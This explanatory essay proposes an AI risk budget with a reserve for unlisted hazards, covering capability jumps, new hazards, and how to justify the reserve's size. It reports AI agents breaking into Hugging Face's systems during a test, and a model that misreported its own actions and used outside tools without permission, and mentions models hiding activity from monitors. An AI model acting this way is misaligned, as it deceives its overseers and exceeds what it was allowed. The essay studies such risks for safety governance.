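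A reserve that keeps growing would eventually leave very little to allocate. At a ratio of 19, it would take 95% of the target and leave each threat model 1.25 in a million. A company that couldn't meet its allocations would have to hold back the model, raise the target or find a reason to lower its estimates. Fisheries managers faced a similar choice with widow rockfish, and reduced the buffer to one tonne. The budget is working as intended if the allocations are unachievable because the risk really is too high, but if the reason is that someone guessed a ratio of 19, the company will probably stop taking the budget seriously.

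These objections count more against raising the reserve above 80% than against returning it to 80% for each new model. At the current pace of development, a company can also avoid measuring jumps in capability by starting every new model at 80% and lowering the reserve only for a model that stays in service long enough to justify it. That would be too cautious for some small updates, but the company would lose little, because the reserve would seldom have fallen far before the next model arrived.

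### Limiting the size of each jump

The company could also make the jumps smaller. If the ratio has fallen to 1, one full jump would take it back to 4. If the company makes four jumps with s = 0.25 each and waits for 20 trials between them, the ratio never rises much above 2. The reserve share then peaks at about 67%, and each threat model gets 8.2 in a million instead of 5. This assumes hazards appear gradually as capability grows. If the ability to help with a particular weapon appears all at once, it will arrive with one of the small jumps, but the company will have fewer other changes to examine at the same time.

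OpenAI proposed something similar in November 2026. Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that limits on superintelligence relative to people should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Both proposals set fixed levels rather than limiting the size of a jump, but they would also divide progress into steps.

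Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has a point if each lab decides for itself whether it has reached a milestone, but the criticism is too harsh if the milestones are demanding and someone else decides.

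For the measurement, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Developers call this average the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results.

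Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). (The risk analyst who worked with Garrick is a different Kaplan.) Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

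| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A reserve that reset only when loss improved would not have reset for the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3, and might not have reset for similar changes for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although models learned to reason at length in between. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so loss may be more informative about the newest models.

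*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, describes two more of Jared Kaplan's objections. A lab could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to reduce unknown hazards could therefore push developers towards a method that produces more of them.

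Labs also can't simply compare their scores. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (pieces of text) than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total score of 10. A model that splits the sentence into 10 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 13 scores 0.77. The second would appear closer to a common limit although it predicts no better.

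Jared Kaplan would track loss along with capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the numbers. These measures suit a reserve better than loss alone. A rise in capability would suggest that the list of hazards is out of date, and a growing ability to evade monitoring would suggest that incident-free use is weaker evidence of safety. Faster research would leave less time to gain experience before the next reset.

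Even a well-measured limit can lead to a larger jump later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that labs held at a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, and might then use all those improvements at once when the limit rose. A limit on the size of each jump would therefore also have to apply to the first model trained after a pause, however long the pause had lasted.

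## What to do with the budget when a new AI hazard is found

The company in the example allows a total risk of 10 in 100,000 a year. Its four listed threat models share 2 of those 10, and the other 8 are in reserve. Suppose its staff find a hazard that none of the four covers. Businesses have begun to let the company's AI agents deal with one another, and one agent's mistake can spread to thousands of others before anyone notices. There is no attacker, and every agent is obeying its owner. The staff estimate the chance of a catastrophe from this hazard at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is twice the allocation of any listed threat model.

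### Three ways to make room

The simplest rule is to take the new hazard's share from the reserve, which falls from 8 to 7. The four existing teams carry on as before.

The company could instead keep the reserve intact and cut the existing allocations to make room for the new hazard. Those allocations add up to 2 and the new hazard needs 1, so each team has to halve its risk, from 0.5 to 0.25.

A third rule keeps the reserve at four times the listed risk. The listed risk is now 3, so the reserve would have to be 12 and the total would be 15, which exceeds the target of 10. To meet the target, the company has to cut the risk from every listed hazard, including the new one, by a third.

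| Risk per 100,000 a year | Before | Charge the reserve | Cut existing allocations | Keep the ratio at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each original threat model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| New hazard | Not listed | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| All listed hazards | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reserve | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Reserve ÷ listed risk | 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 4 |

Cutting only the original allocations can make room for one new hazard, but a second of the same size would leave the four original threat models with nothing. The reserve could cover eight such hazards before it ran out.

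Whichever rule the company chooses, it should probably start by reducing the risk from the new hazard. If every safeguard halves the risk it targets, the first one for the new hazard removes 0.5, while another safeguard for an existing threat model removes only 0.25. Three safeguards would bring the new hazard down to about 0.13 and the listed total to 2.13. The other teams would then need to make only small cuts, even under the third rule.

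### One unknown fewer, or a sign of more

Finding a new hazard can mean that one fewer remains to be found, or it can suggest that the search missed others too. Charging the new hazard's risk to the reserve fits the first interpretation. It would be exactly right if the company somehow knew that there were eight unlisted hazards, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, because finding one would leave seven.

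In practice, the company has only a rough idea of the number. Suppose that it expects eight but would not be surprised by two or fourteen, and that a search has a 10% chance of finding each one. Bayes' theorem then gives the risk that is still unlisted after the search. (The calculation assumes a Poisson distribution whose average is itself uncertain, which gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 6.)

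| Hazards found in the search | Reserve after charging them | Expected risk still unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.9 |

As a search finds more hazards, the remaining reserve shrinks while the estimated risk from unlisted hazards grows. Finding nothing suggests that there is less to find than the company thought, so the reserve could fall. One find is close to what the company should have expected and leaves the estimated unlisted risk almost unchanged. Three finds suggest that the list was much less complete than expected, but charging them to the reserve cuts it to 5 just when the company needs a larger one.

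The answer also depends on how thorough the search was. If it had a 50% chance of finding each hazard, a single find would leave an expected risk of only 2, and a reserve of 7 would be too cautious. The fault tree experiments showed that people tend to overrate their thoroughness, so before each search the company should write down how many hazards it expects to find. It can then compare the result with a prediction that nobody can adjust afterwards.

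### Reserves in project budgets

Project managers have had to write rules for spending reserves. The Project Management Institute, a professional body, teaches a scheme in which each project has two reserves. A contingency reserve covers risks the team has identified and is part of the budget the project manager controls. A management reserve covers unforeseen work within the project's scope, and the manager normally needs approval from above to use it.

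If a crew building a bridge hits an unmapped gas pipe, the contractor can use the management reserve to pay for moving the pipe. If the crew takes twice as long as planned to pour the concrete, the extra cost should be recorded as an overrun. The accounting rules for large US defence contracts make this distinction explicit. Contractors log every transfer into and out of the management reserve, and they may not use the reserve to erase overruns on work already done.

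Some of this applies to an AI risk budget, with two important differences. A contractor pays to move the pipe once, whereas a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year uses up part of the risk budget every year until someone reduces it. The bridge's cost overrun also appears in the accounts, but a risk overrun has to be estimated, often by the team that would have to report it.

An AI company would also have little evidence for how to divide its 8 in 100,000 between the two kinds of reserve. The Shuttle's ratio of 4 came from hazards that engineers had listed but underestimated, so a company that relied on it would put nearly everything in the contingency reserve. But at least one of the three accidents in the reactor record had a cause that analysts had left out. The company might do better to keep one reserve and log the reason for each withdrawal, so that it could split the reserve later.

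### Who decides what counts as new

Suppose that the cyberattack team promised a filter that would let through 1 dangerous request in 100, but the filter it built lets through 3. The team's risk triples from 0.5 to 1.5 in 100,000, so it needs another 1 in 100,000, as much as the new hazard. This is an overrun, and the team should fix the filter or the company should hold back the model. But if the team can describe the requests that got through as a previously unknown type of attack, the reserve will cover the extra risk, and the company can release the model without fixing the filter.

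A rule that only unlisted hazards may draw on the reserve would not solve this. Suppose the filter works as promised, but there are three times as many attackers as the best research had suggested. The risk rises by the same amount, and a reserve based on the Shuttle's record is meant to cover this sort of error, but the rule would prevent its use because cyberattacks were already on the list. It makes more sense to ask whether the evidence about the hazard changed or the team failed to deliver a safeguard.

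Real incidents can be hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That could count as a cyberattack, although no malicious person had asked for it. It might instead count as "loss of control", which in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any autonomous act that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. A company whose cyber risk already exceeds its allocation could also argue that the break-in belongs in neither category.

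Outsiders disagreed with OpenAI about how serious the incident was. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that some experts thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's red lines. OpenAI first gave a model its "Critical" cybersecurity rating in September, but that model was Astra, a newer one that had not been involved in the incident (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders also want to release models, so they would not be neutral judges of whether a hazard was new.

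A shared reserve also favours whoever claims first. The first team to report a problem has 8 in 100,000 available, while a later team that needs 3 in 100,000 may find only 2 left. Teams therefore have a reason to claim early and ask for more than they need. A cap on each withdrawal would help, much as the cap on each source of radiation stops one plant from using the whole dose limit.

Cutting existing allocations to make room for a new hazard discourages people from reporting one. An engineer who reports a new hazard gives four other teams months of extra work, since each has to build another safeguard and repeat its tests. Those teams will want to hear that the hazard isn't real, or that it belongs to someone else. If they expect further cuts, they may also hide any spare room in their allocations. A team whose true risk is 0.3 can keep reporting 0.5, then give up the difference at the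 next cut without doing any extra work. Charging the new hazard to the reserve avoids these problems because reporting it then creates little work for other teams.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and harmful manipulation

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because a known hazard had got worse. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it had regressed in two areas, according to the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

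OpenAI's governance framework already tracked models' ability to deceive and their potential for unauthorised action, so neither problem was a newly discovered hazard. The company treated the test results as an overrun and held back the model, which is what a budget should require. If OpenAI had kept an 80% reserve with loose rules, someone could have proposed using it to cover the extra deception and releasing the model on time.

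OpenAI does not appear to have tightened its limits on any other hazard to make room for GPT-6.1 Astra. It was weighing safety against usefulness, and it gave up a release. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying "there's a trade-off" between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the task gets difficult. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) similarly describes balancing the model's persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

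OpenAI's ratings for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, confirm that it treats hazards separately. The model, released in November, is rated Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Each hazard has its own thresholds, so a high rating for one doesn't reduce the risk OpenAI will accept from the others. In a budget with a single target, more risk from one hazard would leave less room for the other two.

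Safeguards for one hazard can affect another. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If defenders take longer to fix flaws in their software, the delay offsets part of the benefit of blocking attackers. A budget could record this as a small increase in estimated cyber risk, which separate ratings can't do.

In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. This risk, too, was already known. The EU code had listed it in July, and OpenAI's first framework had tracked persuasion since 2023. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, one of the changes that thezvi criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* as downgrading key risks.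 Harmful manipulation then appeared in OpenAI's governance framework in 2026. A hazard can therefore look new to anyone who reads only one company's latest list.

Google DeepMind did not have to tighten anything else when it added manipulation to its framework, because the framework has no total risk target to divide. This has the advantage of making hazards easy to add, but the total risk the company accepts can grow with every addition, as it can under the aircraft rules.

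Manipulation was also added to the list before anyone could quantify its risk. Google DeepMind (2026) still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory" in March. Its researchers randomly assign volunteers to an AI steered towards manipulation, an AI without that steering, or no AI, and measure how much the volunteers' attitudes change. Such an experiment can show that a model is persuasive, but it does not measure the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI estimates probabilities for the other three hazards in its governance framework but says it is still developing an approach for manipulation.

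### Rules for withdrawals, refills and an empty reserve

If only estimated risks counted against the budget, a hazard without an estimate would use none of it. The company should therefore provisionally deduct from the reserve the highest figure in the range its experts will defend, and return any excess when the estimate improves. If they think the risk from manipulation is between 0.1 and 2 in 100,000, the company deducts 2 in 100,000. The team then has a good reason to find out whether the true figure is lower.

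Whoever approves withdrawals from the reserve should not hold a share of the risk budget or be responsible for a release. This could be an outside reviewer or a board committee, using a log that records the size of each withdrawal, the evidence for it and whether the hazard was unlisted or underestimated. OpenAI already limits who may propose changes to its governance framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who may do so, and says that the company assesses the framework at least once a year. Yearly assessments may be too infrequent if a new model can arrive every two months.

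The company could combine two of the rules for refilling the reserve. It would charge a new hazard to the reserve at once, so that nobody has a reason to hide it, and then bring the ratio back to 4 when it introduces its next substantially new model. The reserve should return to 80% at that point anyway. The teams would know in advance when their allocations might change, and they could build the extra safeguards into the new model instead of adding them to the old one. But if the ratio really is 4, the company is running a total risk of 15 in 100,000 until the new model is introduced, which is 50% above its target. It should accept that only for a short, fixed period, and not at all if a hazard is already causing serious incidents.

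Before a model is waiting for release, the company also needs to decide what it will do when the reserve runs low. For example, it could stop releasing more capable models after three new hazards of 1 in 100,000 each, when the listed risk and the reserve would both be 5 in 100,000. If the reserve reached zero, the company would have to restrict models already in use until the listed risk came down, because even a small unlisted hazard would then push the total risk above the target.

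OpenAI's recent pauses suggest what this would involve. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, until they met new security requirements. When it paused again in September, it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". With a budget, the condition for resuming would instead be a number, such as a reserve of at least 5, although the number would depend on the company's own estimates.

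The other way to refill a reserve is to raise the target. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Raising the example company's target from 10 to 15 in 100,000 would restore the ratio of 4 without any new safeguards. This may occasionally be justified, but the company should have to announce it as a decision to accept 50% more risk.

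## Whether any number for unknown AI hazards can be justified

The company in the example must give its reserve a size before it can draw on, refill or exhaust it. It chose 80% by analogy with the Space Shuttle. A critic could say that 80% is too high or too low, or that no figure for hazards nobody has thought of can mean anything.

### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

Philosophers of science faced this last objection when they tried to use Bayes' theorem to choose between theories. Nineteenth-century physicists debated whether light was made of waves or particles, but both theories might have been wrong, so a complete list needed a third option, "neither". Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with naming this option the "catchall hypothesis". Kaplan and Garrick's category N+1 completes a list of accidents in the same way.

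Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The wave theory predicts a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, but "neither" predicts nothing definite because it covers every other theory anyone might propose. Salmon concluded that estimating the probability of the spot under "neither" would mean guessing the future history of science, which nobody can do reliably.

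Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 50% chance that it has missed a large hazard, and then a year passes without any warning signs. If such a hazard had a 90% chance of giving a warning in that time, the probability falls to 9%, but if it gives no warnings, the probability stays at 50%. The company can't tell which figure to use, because it doesn't know what the hazard is or whether it would give a warning.

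Salmon proposed comparing two theories only with each other, which makes the catch-all cancel out. That would let a company say that cyberattacks are twice as likely as weapons, but a risk budget needs a total that includes the catch-all. Salmon also thought it "quite illegitimate" to ignore the catch-all, so his argument does not justify a budget without a reserve.

Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number, but also warned in *Vindication* that if people let suspicions of unspecified errors undermine every test, scepticism will block inquiry. Shimony thought that serious investigators' judgements tend to be reliable once they have looked for errors and found none. By the same reasoning, a vague worry shouldn't stop every AI release, and a company that searches hard for hazards earns some confidence. However, scientists can usually correct a mistaken belief with another experiment,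 while after a catastrophe there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

In a 1962 exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces, the statistician Savage took a more relaxed view. He said that "something else" has a meaningful probability, which may be vague but is usually "definitely very small". Even if that is true, it may not help, because the example company's reserve of 80 in a million is very small but still four times the risk from all the listed hazards combined.

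### Probabilities for things nobody has conceived

Economists and philosophers have since studied awareness growth, which means learning of a possibility you had not considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

A later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), explains how someone can give a probability to an outcome they can't describe. Suppose that each of two medicines can succeed or fail, which makes four combinations. Adding "none of the above" as a third outcome for each medicine, to cover unforeseen side effects, makes nine. A patient can't bet on what an unforeseen side effect will be, but she can bet on whether one will appear, because everyone will be able to see who won. The bets she accepts reveal the probability she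 gives to an unforeseen side effect.

An AI company's staff could similarly bet on whether a serious incident that none of the four threat models covers will happen in the next year. The bets would give the reserve some meaning, but only as a measure of what the staff believe, and the fault tree experiments suggest that their figure would be too low. Bets on a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year would almost never show who was right.

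Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all for "every other way the world might be". They find a catch-all for "things I may have left out" easier to make sense of, because it is only a vaguer version of ordinary reasoning. A cyclist, for example, can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing swooping magpies. People can base a rough probability on how often they have been surprised in similar situations, and should expect more surprises when a situation is new or complex.

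Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every outcome she can list and still reject it because of the outcomes she can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed outcomes are worth +10 on average and the unlisted ones −300. If the unlisted outcomes have a probability of 5%, the expected value is

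0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5

The two sides balance at a probability of about 3%. If the policymaker goes ahead, she is acting as if the probability is lower, even if she refuses to name one. A company that releases a model takes a similar position on unlisted hazards. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger disaster, makes the related point that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The difficulty of estimating the catch-all is therefore a good reason to use a wide range rather than give no figure.

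Steele and Stefánsson also argue that people who expect to become aware of more possibilities should already hold the beliefs they expect to have, on average, afterwards. If past reviews suggest that the next one will raise the company's listed risk from 20 to about 30 in a million, the company should plan for 30 now. This is a practical way to turn a record of surprises into a number, but the number covers only the hazards the company expects to discover.

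The theory gives less guidance once someone finds a new hazard. In Karni and Vierø's 2010 model, a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so the ratios between them stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. Suppose you suspect that your partner is having an affair with a friend, and then realise that the two may be planning you a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, learning that mistakes can spread between AI agents might make loss of control seem more likely relative to weapons. The theory also doesn't determine how much probability to keep for the next surprise. In Karni and Vierø's later model, the sense of ignorance can shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery.

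### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A stronger case for a reserve comes from asking how reliable the risk estimate is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion really gives the probability if its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

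P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI company calculates a risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. The ratio of unknown to known risk is therefore about 10, which is higher than any in NASA's table.

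A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

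The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Risk if the calculation is flawed | Total risk | Reserve share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million | 99% |

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be alive to make that observation if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

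An estimate of 1 in a million can be too high by at most 1 in a million, but it can be too low by almost any amount. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply their argument to itself. If there were a 90% chance that the correction in the AI example was mistaken, the best estimate would still be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 in a million, twice the original figure.

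A company that compares its listed risk with its target, with no margin elsewhere, in effect sets the second term of the equation to zero. That is correct only if the analysis can't be flawed or if a flaw could do no harm, and no AI company can show either. Zero is therefore the only value the company can rule out. But a token reserve of 1% would hardly be better, and it might persuade people that someone had dealt with the problem.

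A fixed ratio also works poorly when the calculated risk is very low. In this example, if better safeguards cut the calculated risk from 1 in a million to 0.1 in a million, the total falls only from 11 in a million to about 10, because the chance of a flaw hasn't changed. A reserve of four times the calculated risk would shrink to 0.4 in a million, far less than the 10 in a million that the possible flaw adds. A company with a very low estimate therefore needs a minimum reserve that doesn't fall with the estimate.

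### Choosing a number without measuring it

A town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour decides how much danger to accept in return for quicker journeys, and it can defend that decision with evidence about crashes at different speeds. An 80% reserve can be the same kind of decision. The company chooses to stay within its target even if the hazards it has missed carry four times the risk of those it has listed. People can then disagree about whether to prepare for a ratio of 4 without claiming that anyone has measured it.

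Such a choice is accountable only if someone can be blamed for it. The company should name the person or board that chose the figure, publish the ratio it covers, and say in advance what would change it. The company might change the figure to 90% if an outside team found two serious hazards missing from the list. It should also be able to identify a release that the reserve delayed or a safeguard that it made necessary. NASA's example would fail this test because the margin left the designers' limit unchanged.

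Regulators have defended unmeasured margins in court before. The court that upheld the 10% margin for New York's reservoirs did not want the lack of a rigorous method to stop EPA from acting, and it gave some weight to the state's plan to revise the limits later. If a regulator required an 80% reserve and an AI company sued because nobody could prove the figure, the first of these reasons would apply even more strongly, since the proof might not come until a catastrophe had happened.

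An AI company's own figure should not get the same deference. EPA used its judgement to restrict pollution, whereas a company that chose a 10% reserve would use its judgement to permit its own release. A plan to revise the limits is also worth much less for AI, because a catastrophe may leave no chance to revise them.

Judges can't settle the science themselves, but they can ask how likely it is to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The physicist Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far greater than that, so the figure alone should not reassure a court. A judge could ask who had tried to find an error, whether they were independent and what they had found.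 The same questions apply to a company's claim that its list of threat models is sufficient.

### Short lists and tempting reserves

A reserve proportional to listed risk rewards a company for listing less. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, each with a true risk of 100 in a million. The thorough company lists hazards with a total risk of 20, adds four times that for unknown hazards, and reports 100. The careless company lists only 5, so by the same rule it reports 25 and its model looks four times safer. It has missed 95, so its reserve should have been 19 times its listed risk. If it released a model four times as dangerous and listed the same share of the risk, it would report 100 while the true risk was 400.

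Requiring both companies to hold a fixed reserve of 80 in a million would make the comparison fairer, since the careless company would report 85 instead of 25. But that company could still let its listed risk grow from 5 to 20 before reaching the target. The better remedy is to have someone else draw up a minimum list of hazards. A company would have to enter a deliberately pessimistic figure for any hazard on that list it had not assessed, much as the US nuclear regulator expects for known omissions.

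A regulator could also start every company at a ratio of 9 and allow 4 only after an outside team had searched for missing hazards. This would reward a thorough search, but the regulator would have to choose the team carefully, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things. The rule would not fully compensate for a very short list, since even a ratio of 9 is less than half the careless company's 19.

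The other practical objection is that people use up reserves they can see. A manager with a model ready for release will notice a risk allowance of 80 in a million that no team is using. The one-tonne buffer for widow rockfish somewhat supports this worry.

Hiding the reserve in cautious assumptions would make it harder to spend, but also harder to check, as EPA found with Lake Champlain. Without any reserve, the company would allocate the 80 in a million at the start, as aviation regulators did with their whole target. Rules for withdrawals are better than either option. The company could also describe the same budget as a cap of 20 in a million on listed hazards. A manager who wanted more would then have to ask to exceed a limit, which is harder to justify than using up a surplus.

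### Protections that need no number

Companies can protect people from unlisted hazards without estimating their probability. They can increase capability in smaller steps, monitor models in use, make releases reversible, and add independent layers of defence. Each measure works against only some surprises.

| Protection | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | The danger grows gradually with capability | A dangerous ability appears all at once |
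| Monitoring | The hazard gives early signs | The model hides what it is doing, or the harm is immediate |
| Reversible release | Someone notices in time to withdraw the model | People already have copies of the model or dangerous instructions from it |
| Independent layers | The hazard defeats only one layer | One cause defeats them all |

For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. If it publishes the model for download, it can't recall the copies, so a hazard discovered a month later is much harder to contain.

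Aviation offers the best argument for relying on such protections alone, because airliners have been acceptably safe without a reserve. But aircraft designers can learn from decades of flights and accident investigations, and they have a clear rule for rejecting a design, which is that no single failure may be catastrophic. An AI company told only to monitor its model has no such rule, and could keep adding monitors without knowing whether the model was safe enough to release. A risk target with a reserve at least requires the company to argue that the remaining risk is below a stated level.

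These protections can still reduce the reserve a company needs. Suppose its listed risk is 20 in a million and its unlisted risk is 80 in a million. Monitoring that stops half of the unlisted accidents, but none of the listed ones, cuts the unlisted risk to 40 and the reserve share from 80% to 67%. A safeguard that halves both risks cuts the total from 100 to 50 but leaves the reserve share at 80%. A filter for known weapon recipes might halve only the listed risk, which would cut the total to 90 but raise the reserve share to 89%.

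Independent layers can also protect against flaws in the risk analysis. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining several arguments. Physicists expected any black holes the collider produced to evaporate at once. In case they were wrong, the study included another argument, that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

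In the earlier AI example, adding a second argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would cut the total risk from 11 in a million to just over 1 in a million, if the two arguments were completely independent. If one flaw in ten affected both arguments, the total would be 2 in a million and the reserve would still make up 50% of it. Two teams that rely on the same tests, or use the same model to check their work, may share far more than one flaw in ten. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" assesses the risk, and that the two repeatedly criticize each other's work.

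Before a company lowers its reserve because of a protection, it should test that protection against hazards its designers don't know about. An outside team could create 20 harmless imitations of new hazards and release them into a test system without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff caught and stopped 10, the company would have some evidence for halving its estimate of the unlisted risk. If they caught and stopped only two, the reserve should stay close to 80%.
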